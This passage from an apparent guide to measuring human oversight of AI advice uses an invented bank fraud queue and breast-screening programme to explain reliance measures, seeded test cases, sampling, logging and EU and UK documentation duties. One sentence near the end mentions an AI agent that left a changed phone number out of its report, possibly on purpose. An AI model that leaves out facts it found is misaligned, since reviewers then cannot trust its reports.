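*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) divides failures of appropriate reliance into over-reliance (accepting bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice). A single number can't measure both, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often assess reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

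With a judgement-first order, the bank can calculate both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures, each limited to cases where the first answer and the recommendation differ. For a decision with two options, such as block or release, they are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match a right recommendation ÷ all wrong first answers that met a right recommendation

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite a wrong recommendation ÷ all right first answers that met a wrong recommendation

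Suppose Clara, another analyst reviewing the example queue, judges all 400 payments before seeing the AI's recommendations. Her accuracy is 85% both on the payments the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong.

- The AI is right about 360 payments, and Clara's first answer is wrong for 54 of those. She switches to the AI's answer on 36, so her relative AI reliance is 36 ÷ 54 = 67%.
- The AI is wrong about 40 payments, and Clara's first answer is right for 34 of those. She keeps her answer on 20, so her relative self-reliance is 20 ÷ 34 = 59%.

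The reviewer overrides 38 recommendations, 20 of them correctly. With the AI's help, she judges 362 payments correctly, compared with 340 on her own and 360 for the AI alone.

The switch fraction, a cruder measure, is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Clara's is 50 out of 88, or 57%, which doesn't show that 14 of her 50 switches were mistakes. None of these measures covers the six payments that Clara and the AI both got wrong from the start. The measures also describe only how Clara works when she has to answer before seeing the AI's answer. She may rely on the AI more on days when its answer is already on her screen.

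### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to override

A reviewer may miss errors because wrong recommendations look the same to them as right ones, or because they see a problem but hesitate to override. Signal detection theory separates the two. It began as a way of studying how people pick out faint signals, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking an AI's work. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI:

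discrimination: *d′* = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. Discrimination is usually written *d′*, which is a different quantity from *d*, the share of errors caught. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to override.

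Clara overrides 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations, so *d* is 50%, and 18 of the 360 right ones, so *f* is 5%. Her discrimination is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64, and her criterion is half of that, 0.82.

Alma never overrides a right recommendation, so her override rate for these is 0%, and z(0%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, which changes Clara's figures very little. The table uses this correction for all its figures. It also adds Dario, who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as Clara can but overrides much more readily.

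| Invented analyst | Errors caught (of 40) | Right recommendations overridden (of 360) | Override rate | Discrimination | Criterion | Payments right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 32 | 0 | 8% | 3.8 | 1.1 | 392 |
| Boris | 4 | 28 | 8% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 336 |
| Clara | 20 | 18 | 9.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 362 |
| Dario | 32 | 74 | 26.5% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 318 |

Dario catches as many errors as Alma, so they would score the same on a test that counted only errors caught, but he gets 74 fewer payments right. Dario needs a different standard for when to override a recommendation, whereas Boris needs training, better information or another job.

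Reluctance to override isn't a fault when the AI is usually right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before the reviewer acts. If correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to:

required strength of evidence = (share of right recommendations ÷ share of wrong ones) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)

Of the AI's 330 recommendations to release, 315 are right and 15 are wrong, a ratio of 21 to 1. By the merchant's estimates from the fraud experiments, blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value and releasing a fraud costs 3 times its value. The required strength of evidence is 21 × 0.8 ÷ 3 = 5.6, so an analyst should override "release" only on seeing something at least 5.6 times as common among the frauds the AI would release as among the honest payments it would release. A new shipping address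 alone might not be enough.

Berger and colleagues find in their model that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Clara's AI is more accurate than she is. If her discrimination stayed the same, the override rate that would get the most payments right is, in theory, about 4.4%, less than half her present rate. She would get about 366 payments right but catch only 12 of the AI's errors instead of 20. A bank that used signal detection to improve accuracy could therefore end up with reviewers who catch fewer of the AI's errors, so it has to decide beforehand what each kind of error costs.

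The meaning of *c*'s sign depends on what a study treats as the signal, which matters when comparing published figures. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so in their work a positive value means that people tend to reject the AI's advice.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they require before deciding, even when accuracy and agreement look the same. In its comparison, tools that help people test hypotheses kept the criterion close to where it was without AI.

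### Review time

Review time is easy to measure and can show that a real review didn't happen. Nobody can compare two addresses, a device and a card history in two seconds, and Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim was damning for the same reason. But an average can hide very short reviews. An analyst who spends five seconds on each of 300 payments and four and a half minutes on each of the other 100 averages 71 seconds, which looks like steady work. The share of decisions made in under ten seconds would reveal more.

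A long review time is weak evidence that an analyst reviewed a recommendation well. The analyst may have been answering an email with the payment open, or carefully reading the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports the second possibility. It studied 36 people overseeing AI agents whose work contained defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found the defects varied greatly. A bank that tracked clicks, minutes or confidence would have judged these people diligent even when they missed defects.

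### Seeded cases and the precedent from baggage screening

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to put seeded cases in their queue. A seeded case has a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. The share of these errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of *d*.

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for more than two decades, because real bombs are too rare to use for measuring screeners' performance. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener stops the bag or lets it pass, the software records the decision and reveals that the threat was artificial. The screener can then check the real bag again without the added image.

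To measure the effect of a wrong recommendation, a bank can show the same seeded fraudulent payments to some analysts with the AI's recommendation and to others without it. If analysts catch 80% of the frauds without a recommendation and 50% when the AI recommends "release", the wrong recommendation lowers the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The airport method doesn't measure this effect, because no system tells the screener that the bag is safe.

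Some of the test cases should have correct recommendations. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything suspicious, and the bank would learn nothing about *f*. Ghanem includes matched cases without flaws for this reason.

Seeded errors can be easier to catch than the AI's own. If staff invent a fraud, they may make it look like what people think fraud looks like, while the AI's real errors are disproportionately payments that would fool anyone. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

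miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

If analysts miss 30% of the seeded errors but 60% of the errors that customers later report, the ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2, and the seeded test makes oversight look much better than it is. Ghanem proposes this ratio as a measure of independence but has not tested it experimentally. A practical response is to build the seeded cases from the AI's own past mistakes and replace them regularly, since reviewers will start to recognise repeated cases.

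Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make people better at finding them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images that resembled baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Two seeded cases a day would hardly matter in the invented fraud queue, which already has 40 errors. In the invented screening programme, where the AI fails to flag one cancer in 1,000 mammograms, adding four more would make such cases five times as common. Radiologists might then examine unflagged mammograms more carefully, which would be good for patients during the test, but the results would overstate how well radiologists do without seeding.

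### Keeping seeded errors away from customers and patients

A deliberately wrong recommendation should never be attached to a live case. In the invented fraud queue, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Staff copy a closed payment whose true status the bank knows, and change the name, card number and dates.
2. The software adds a wrong recommendation and places the copy in the queue with a marker that analysts cannot see.
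3. The analyst decides. The software intercepts the decision, so no money moves and no customer gets a message.
4. The screen tells the analyst at once that this was a test, before they phone anyone or pass the case to a senior colleague.
5. The software removes the copy and keeps it out of the fraud statistics and out of the data used to retrain the AI. At the end of the day, someone checks that no seeded case is left in the queue.

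A hospital can do the same with old mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows, filed under test identities that cannot generate a letter or enter a patient's record. If its systems cannot guarantee this separation, it should run the test in a separate session, even though radiologists will then know that they are being tested and will probably read more carefully.

Seeded cases can also do harm by taking time from real ones. The time lost is negligible with two a day at 72 seconds each, but not with a large batch on a day with a backlog, so the person running the test needs the authority to suspend it. Reviewers should know that seeding happens, though not when. They will find out anyway, and an analyst who suspects a secret test may start to treat odd-looking customers as fakes.

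### Withheld samples

A withheld sample uses real cases instead of artificial, seeded ones. Analysts decide a random share of live cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI still produces one in the background, so the bank can compare how well the analysts do alone, how well they do with the AI, and how well the AI does alone.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding things oversight can achieve: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Seeded cases test error detection. Testing whether people and the AI do better together requires a comparison like the one in a withheld sample. A withheld sample also gives some idea of whether people could take over, because analysts who have forgotten how to judge a payment without the AI will do badly on it.

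In this comparison, Clara would score 85% alone and 90.5% with the AI, and the AI would score 90% by itself. But an analyst who knows that no recommendation is coming may work harder than usual, which would make the AI look less helpful than it is. The analyst may also do worse at first if they haven't judged a payment unaided for months.

Withholding a useful recommendation can harm someone. The large Swedish trial of breast screening found more cancers with AI than without, so it would be hard to justify issuing a result that ignored the AI's output. The screening programme could instead record the radiologist's decision, then show the radiologist the output before sending the woman her result. The recorded decision serves as the measurement, and the woman still benefits from the AI. But a radiologist who expects a second chance may be less careful the first time.

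### Unflagged samples

None of the methods described so far can detect a fraud that never entered the queue. To find such frauds, the bank needs to review a sample of cases the system did not flag. This sample can also show that the threshold for flagging is too high.

The weakness of sampling unflagged cases is that errors among them are rare, so a small sample can miss them. Suppose the invented bank lets 50,000 payments a day through without a flag, and analysts find no fraud in a random 500 of them. A fraud rate as high as 0.6% would still produce a sample with no fraud about one time in twenty. The bank can conclude only that it is probably missing fewer than 300 frauds a day. Its queue catches at most 60, so it could still be missing more fraud than it catches.

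With a purely random sample, analysts would therefore have to review many payments for each fraud they found. The bank could examine a larger share of the payments just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to represent all 50,000. It should still sample some payments with very low scores, because the AI might give a new kind of fraud a very low score. Analysts will also miss some of these frauds, because they look at the same data the AI used when it scored them too low.

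### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the earlier decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Most checks concentrate on overrides, so they can miss rubber-stamping, which produces agreements.

The second reviewer also makes mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the first reviewer was wrong. Clara accepts 362 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If a colleague who is right 85% of the time, independently of Clara and the AI, reviews 100 of these cases blind, the colleague will disagree with Clara on about 19. About 5 of those will be errors that Clara let through, and the other 14 will be the colleague's own mistakes. A manager who counted every disagreement as Clara's error would overstate her errors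 almost fourfold. Someone has to settle the disagreements, preferably with new information such as a call to the customer.

Agreement between two reviewers can be misleading if both learned the job from the same AI, because they may overlook the same things it does.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an analyst catches 15 of 30 seeded errors. The best estimate of *d* is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. An analyst who catches a third of the AI's errors provides much less protection than one who catches two thirds.

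| Seeded errors caught | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 150 of 300 | 50% | 44% to 56% |

Making the interval about a third as wide takes ten times as many cases. At two seeded errors a day, one analyst would need 150 working days to reach 300, and by then the AI and the fraudsters may both have changed. Ten analysts together could reach 300 in 15 days, so results for a team are much more useful than results for one person. However, cases from the same few analysts resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater than the table shows.

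Ranking individual analysts by how many of 30 errors they catch would be unfair. A gap as large as 15 versus 20 would arise by chance almost one time in five between two equally good analysts. Thirty cases are still enough to identify a very poor performer, because an analyst who catches only 2 almost certainly misses most errors.

Withheld samples need more cases, because the differences are usually smaller. The bank would need about 360 payments reviewed without the recommendation to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between Clara's 85% alone and her 90.5% with the AI. If it withheld the recommendation for a tenth of the queue, collecting those cases would take nine days, plus the time needed to learn which payments were fraudulent.

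### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of the calculations that use live cases assume that the bank eventually learns whether each payment was fraudulent, but often it doesn't. If an analyst releases a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will probably report it. When an analyst blocks an honest one, however, the purchase never happens, and the bank may never find out that the payment was honest.

The AI in the invented queue recommends blocking 70 payments, of which 25 are honest. Suppose the analyst accepts all 70 recommendations, and only 10 of the 25 customers complain. If the bank counts the other 60 payments as fraud, it will record 86% of the recommendations to block as correct, when the true figure is 64%. Even if it learns of all 15 frauds among the payments the AI recommended releasing, it will count 25 errors instead of 40 and put the AI's overall error rate at 6.25% instead of 10%.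 The bank will then overestimate the largest share of errors its analysts could be catching. With an override rate of 2%, it would calculate a maximum of 32%, when the true maximum is 20%.

Complaints are an incomplete and biased sample. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may stay silent because they don't know how to object or fear that objecting will count against them. A customer who has another card may use it instead of complaining.

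Intervention can also hide whether a prediction was right. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) observes that police data usually leave out what the police did. If officers protect a woman and no further violence follows, her case is recorded as low risk, even though the protection may have lowered the risk. In the VioGén study of 7,147 reports, only 17% of the cases rated medium risk or higher led to a new report. This may be because the system exaggerates the risk or because the protection works.

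That study tried to separate these explanations using 194 cases in which VioGén had found some risk but the women had no police protection. The rate of new violence was 38.7%, compared with 13.6% in protected cases. Martínez Garay concludes that protection reduces violence and that VioGén probably also overestimates the risk. The comparison is weak because the 194 cases were ones that a later report had brought back to the police, which left out women who never returned. Withdrawing protection at random would allow a better comparison, but it would be unethical.

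A bank has more freedom. It could call a random sample of customers whose payments it blocked and ask whether they had made them. It could also release a few of the smaller payments that the AI recommends blocking, chosen at random, cover any losses itself, and see which payments customers report as fraud. If it released 2 of the 70 each day and each was worth $50, it would lose at most $100 a day in refunds. This would give it an estimate of the AI's false alarms that doesn't depend on who complains.

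In breast screening, the missing outcomes are those of the women whom radiologists clear. A woman who is recalled has further tests, which reveal a false alarm within weeks. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the programme may not learn of it for two or three years. Until then, a radiologist who agreed with the AI in clearing her will appear to have been right.

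## Documenting the oversight

By the time a breast-screening programme learns of a missed cancer, it may have upgraded the AI and changed its threshold, and the radiologist may have left. Anyone judging whether the oversight worked will depend on two documents. The oversight record, written before launch, sets out who reviews what, what powers they have, and how the organisation will test the oversight. The case log holds what the software stored about each decision.

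### What to write before launch

Almost any result can look acceptable afterwards if no one wrote down what they expected. If analysts in the invented fraud queue override 2% of recommendations, the bank can take this as proof that the AI is good. If it had written down beforehand that it expected at least 5%, it would have to explain the gap.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It says they should instead name the reviewer and document the reviewer's authority, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route, and what happens when the AI behaves abnormally.

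Even naming who holds the decision can be hard. Gaube and colleagues created a template for documenting oversight and tried it on four cases, including hiring. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the job to the other. An organisation should also name who sets the thresholds, because in the fraud queue a threshold determines the outcome of far more payments than any analyst does.

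The AI's known error rates help establish what reviewers could reasonably have been expected to catch. The bank should list them separately for each kind of recommendation, because the invented system is wrong in 36% of its recommendations to block but only 4.5% of its recommendations to release. The bank should also record blind spots, including anything nobody has measured.

An oversight record should include caseload, minutes per case and any productivity targets alongside reviewers' formal powers, because those powers have little effect if reviewers' working conditions keep them from using them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged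 or forbade changes. A record that listed only the advisers' authority would have missed these constraints.

The record should also give the order in which information appears, because an analyst's agreement with the AI means much less if the analyst saw the recommendation first.

The person who can stop the system needs grounds for doing so that they can observe quickly, since customers may take days to report fraud. The AI in our invented example recommends blocking about 70 of 400 payments a day. If the payments are unrelated, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 8, so chance would almost never produce a count below 40 or above 100. Such a count might reflect a real wave of fraud rather than a fault, but the manager should find out which.

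*VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), recommends that an organisation assess how risky a use is before counting human review as protection, then specify the review as a control and validate it. The bank should therefore first record what would happen if analysts accepted every AI recommendation. Each day, 15 frauds would go through and 25 honest customers would have a payment blocked. The bank can claim lower figures once it has tested its analysts.

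### "A human makes the final decision"

Many descriptions of oversight state that a person makes the final decision. This could be true of an analyst who investigates every payment and of one who clicks "accept" 400 times. The statement identifies who formally decides but not how much the AI's output influences the decision, which is what a later investigator most needs to know.

A statement of influence fills that gap. Suppose the bank ran a pilot before launch in which analysts judged 400 payments before seeing the recommendation, and the results matched Clara's in the earlier example. The bank could then write:

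> An analyst decides whether to block or release each held payment and can override any recommendation. In the pilot, analysts' decisions matched the AI's recommendation on 78% of payments before they saw it and 90.5% afterwards. They changed 50 of 400 decisions to match the AI, and 14 of those changes were mistakes. The system alone decides which payments to hold, and no analyst sees the rest.

The difference between 78% and 90.5% is a simple measure of influence, and the 14 mistakes show that some of the influence was harmful. A sceptical reader can check both against the logs. With 400 payments, though, the share of changed decisions could plausibly be between about 9% and 16%, and analysts may rely on the AI more when they see its answer from the start. The bank should therefore date the statement, describe the pilot and replace the figures when it has better ones.

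A bank's lawyers may prefer to describe a score's influence vaguely, because admitting that it strongly influences decisions could help a customer argue that a decision was automated, as the EU court's SCHUFA ruling allows in some circumstances. But a regulator could estimate that influence from the decisions even if the document omits it. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume decisions are automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and an organisation that wants to rebut that presumption needs figures on how heavily its staff rely on them.

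Influence isn't a fault in itself. Most of the changes in the pilot corrected an analyst's mistake, and a bank whose analysts ignored the AI completely would be wasting its money. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) explains that UK government departments use the standard to describe tools that have a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. A tool can therefore be covered even when an official makes the decision.

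### A completed record for the invented fraud queue

Everything in this record is invented, including the staffing and the limits.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Block or release each held card payment, about 400 a day. The analyst who opens the payment decides. |
| Decided without review | The system releases about 50,000 other payments a day. The head of fraud operations sets the holding threshold. |
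| AI | Model 3.2. Recommends "block" at a score of 600 or more. |
| Known errors | Per day: 15 frauds among 330 "release" recommendations and 25 honest payments among 70 "block" recommendations. |
| Blind spots | Frauds that resemble the customer's usual shopping. Nobody knows how many frauds the system fails to hold. |
| Influence | Agreement with the AI rose from 78% to 90.5% once analysts saw its recommendation. Of 50 changed decisions, 14 were mistakes (pilot, 400 payments). |
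| Powers | Analysts can override any recommendation without approval, phone the customer or escalate. They have no target for payments cleared. |
| Training | Two days, including 30 real cases in which the AI was wrong. |
| Caseload | Two analysts, 200 payments each, two minutes per payment on average. Above 220 each, the duty manager calls in a third. |
| Order of information | Recommendation shown with the payment. For a random 40 a day, the analyst records a judgement first. |
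| Expected override rate | 5% to 12.5% overall: 18% to 32% for "block", 2% to 8% for "release". Assumes analysts catch 50% to 80% of errors and override no more than 5% of correct recommendations. |
| Escalation | Doubtful payments go to a senior analyst within 30 minutes. Three similar AI errors in a week go to the model team, which replies within five working days. |
| Who can stop it | The duty fraud manager, at any hour, without asking anyone. |
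| Grounds for stopping | Fewer than 40 or more than 100 "block" recommendations in a day, missing payment data, or an override rate outside the range for a week. |
| After a stop | Analysts decide held payments without recommendations. Senior analysts help if a backlog forms. |
| Tests | Two seeded cases and 50 unflagged payments a day, plus the 40 judgement-first payments. Full review 90 days after launch. |
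| Owner | Head of fraud operations, by name, with signature and date. |

Some of these entries commit the bank to spending money. At two minutes each, 200 payments take six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves time in an eight-hour shift for breaks and difficult cases. If the bank later cuts the team to one analyst, it has to change the entry, and anyone investigating a rise in missed frauds can see when the entry changed.

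The training entry reflects the EDPS's claim that experiencing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. Earlier reviews of aviation research were more pessimistic about training, so the bank shouldn't count training as protection until the seeded cases show an effect.

An override rate outside the range gives the bank a reason to investigate, but the bank cannot use the range to certify its analysts. Even Boris, who catches only a tenth of the AI's errors, would fall inside it.

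### What changes for breast screening

An expected override range would be nearly useless in the hypothetical screening programme, where most flags are false alarms. The programme could instead record how many women it expects radiologists to recall from the flagged mammograms and how many from the unflagged ones. It should also tell radiologists that one cancer in six gets no flag, which is easy to overlook when there is only one cancer among 900 unflagged mammograms.

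If two radiologists read each mammogram, the record needs to show whether the second can see the first one's answer, when each sees the AI's output, and who decides when they disagree. It should also list the scanners and software version in use when the error rates were measured. A new scanner or a software upgrade would then be a reason to check the AI again, and to stop using it if it fails.

Stopping the AI is more disruptive if it has replaced a second reader. For every 1,000 mammograms, the programme would have to find radiologists for 1,000 extra readings or accept a single reading. If the record gives someone the power to stop the AI but identifies no spare radiologists, that person may feel unable to do so. Gaube and colleagues illustrate an intermediate possibility, in which the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected type of case and reports the problem to the vendor.

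### What to log for each case

Suppose the $900 camera payment from the fraud queue was one of the 40 that day for which the analyst had to answer first. The log might look like this:

| Logged item | Invented entry | Use to a later investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Model 3.2, "block" at 600 | Separates errors made before and after an upgrade |
| Recommendation | "Release", score 560 | Establishes what the analyst saw |
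| First judgement | "Block", confidence 3 out of 5 | Establishes the analyst's view without the AI |
| Final decision | "Release" | Reveals any change |
| Times | Opened 14:02:10, first judgement 14:03:25, final decision 14:03:39 | Separates time on the payment from time on the disagreement |
| Reason | "Card in use for six years" | Can be compared with the evidence |
| Evidence displayed | Saved copy of the addresses, device and card history | Preserves facts that may change |
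| Outcome, added later | Customer reported fraud after nine days | Allows the bank to count errors |

The analyst spent 75 seconds on the payment and got it right. After seeing the recommendation, the analyst switched to the wrong answer in 14 seconds, giving a reason that had been on the screen all along. The recommendation probably changed the decision. If the bank had logged only "released by analyst, 14:03", it would look as if the analyst had missed the fraud, and the bank might respond with more fraud training when the problem was how the analyst used the AI.

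An investigator cannot separate these explanations as easily for the 360 payments a day that have no first judgement, but the other fields still help. Recording the model version lets the bank find every decision that a faulty release may have affected, and saving a copy of the evidence prevents anyone from judging the analyst by facts that appeared later. The software should also log when it was down and when someone switched the recommendations off, or the bank may count unaided decisions as assisted ones.

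Reasons for accepting a recommendation matter as much as reasons for overriding one. If the bank collects reasons only for overrides, it will have no explanation from the analyst when they accept a wrong recommendation. As suggested earlier, analysts could pick one deciding fact in every case and write a fuller reason for a random tenth of cases.

When an AI agent prepares the file, the log also has to cover how the agent prepared it. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that it could include the sources the agent accessed, the tools it used and the decisions it left to people. In the earlier example, the agent left a recently changed phone number out of its report. If the log lists every record the agent opened, the bank can tell whether the agent never found the change or found it and omitted it. These faults need different fixes, and the bank can't tell them apart from the report alone.

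### Official requirements in late 2026

The AI Act divides the documentation between the provider and the deployer. *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the oversight measures, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A hospital could copy much of this into its oversight record, but it would still need to check the system's error rates on its own scanners and patients.

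The system must also record events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, whose logs must include who verified each result. Screening software could apparently comply, therefore, without logging a radiologist's first judgement or reasons.

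The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, and to suspend it and notify the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is far too short for breast screening, because most missed cancers come to light much later. The IAPP adds that companies with a retention policy often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

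None of these three articles requires the deployer to write one document describing its oversight. Article 27 comes closer. It requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use AI to score credit, to describe in advance how they will implement oversight, but it does not apply to AI in medical devices or to fraud detection.

These duties will not apply before December 2027. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the main regime, so screening software will have to meet both the AI Act and medical-device law. The fraud queue would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, so the bank would keep its oversight record mainly to manage the system and to answer questions under data protection law.

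In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) became mandatory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies in 2025, but private banks have no duty to publish records. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* counts 125 published records. An older version of the standard, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, has fields for the information a tool gives the decision maker, the decisions people take (including any review), and the training they need. A record describes the tool as a whole and does not log individual cases.

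The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves unexpectedly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers roles and event logs, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. The lack of finished standards was the main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

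| Item | Closest official requirement |
|---|---|
| Error rates and blind spots | AI Act, Article 13 |
| Reviewers' training and authority | AI Act, Article 26; the ATRS for training |
| Information shown to the reviewer | AI Act, Article 13; ATRS |
| Who can stop the system | AI Act, Article 26; NIST framework |
| Model version and recommendation | AI Act, Article 12, and ISO/IEC 42001 on event logs |
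| Minutes per case, expected override range, first judgement, reason for accepting | No specific requirement in any of these |

The last row contains the most useful evidence about whether a reviewer added anything. An organisation could meet every specific requirement in the table and still be unable to tell a good reviewer like Alma from a poor one like Boris.

### Reasons typed by rote

Analysts who must give 400 reasons a day will soon start giving whichever reason is quickest. Even a reason the analyst believes may have come from the AI, as it often did in the coding-agent experiment.

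The bank can make the reasons more informative by offering options that are either true or false for each payment. If an analyst chooses "billing address matches" and it doesn't match, the software can detect the error. One false reason could be a slip, but false reasons on a fifth of payments would suggest that the analyst wasn't looking. True reasons are weaker evidence that the analyst was looking, because the analyst may have picked an option that fits nearly every payment.

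Choosing a reason from the list might take an analyst three seconds per payment, which adds up to 20 minutes a day across 400 payments. If analysts choose the same reason nine times in ten, the bank should either redesign the list or drop it and use the 20 minutes to have analysts judge more payments before they see the AI's recommendation. That order makes it harder for them to copy the AI.

### Surveillance of staff

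A log that times every decision to the second also records how analysts spend their working day, and managers could use it to rank them by speed. That would encourage the quick agreement that oversight is supposed to prevent. The EDPS cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which targets for the number of welfare debt notices led staff to process them without proper review. It also warns that people can exercise real judgement only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system.

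The bank could give managers only team results, with codes in place of analysts' names. A small audit group could look up an individual for reasons listed in the oversight record, such as missing nearly all of 30 seeded errors. Unless a law requires the full log, the bank could delete exact times after a few months and keep the decisions for longer. It should explain these rules to analysts before launch. For high-risk systems at work, Article 26 will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives about the system, but that notice may not explain how managers will use the logs.

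This doesn't remove the objection entirely. Fully anonymous logs would protect analysts best, but then nobody could find and help an analyst who misses almost everything. The bank has to monitor individual analysts to some extent, and those analysts should have a say in the limits.

### When a logged disagreement turns out to be wrong

If a radiologist dismisses an AI flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, a log of the flag and the dismissal could look terrible in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment on this problem. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in the brain.

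The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the description. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore made the radiologist's position considerably worse, while agreeing with a wrong one gave little protection.

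Information about the AI's errors changed the verdicts. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people who learn that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. If a hospital recorded before launch that 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismissed a flag would have a much better defence than if the hospital had to reconstruct the figure for a trial.

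In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team then had 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI finding of bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. A hospital that has its radiologists read twice therefore has a legal reason to log the first reading, since it may otherwise be unable to prove it took place.

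Doctors may also be judged more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice on treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. American participants rated each dose about 0.4 points less reasonable on a seven-point scale when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. German doctors and German laypeople each showed a clear effect for only one of the two doses. All the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally consider the rejections unreasonable.

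These experiments are a rough guide to real trials. Participants read short descriptions in which the patient had already come to harm, and they did not hear competing experts or take part in jury deliberations. None of the experiments compared a hospital that kept logs with one that didn't.

Keeping no log would not reliably protect the radiologist either. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer could then find a flag the radiologist dismissed, and the radiologist would have no record of why. Fear of lawsuits may also push radiologists to follow flags they doubt, as two readers in the aneurysm study said they would. Having to log reasons only for dismissals would add to that pressure.

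The hardest case for logging is a radiologist who first judges a mammogram suspicious, then sees that the AI has not flagged it, and clears the woman. If the woman has cancer, the log will show that the radiologist's first judgement was right and that the radiologist dropped it. Neither of Bernstein's experiments tested how jurors would react to that. A hospital can promise in its oversight record not to discipline anyone for an honest first judgement or a reasoned change of mind. This may keep the logs truthful, but it would not bind a court.

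## The review after 90 days

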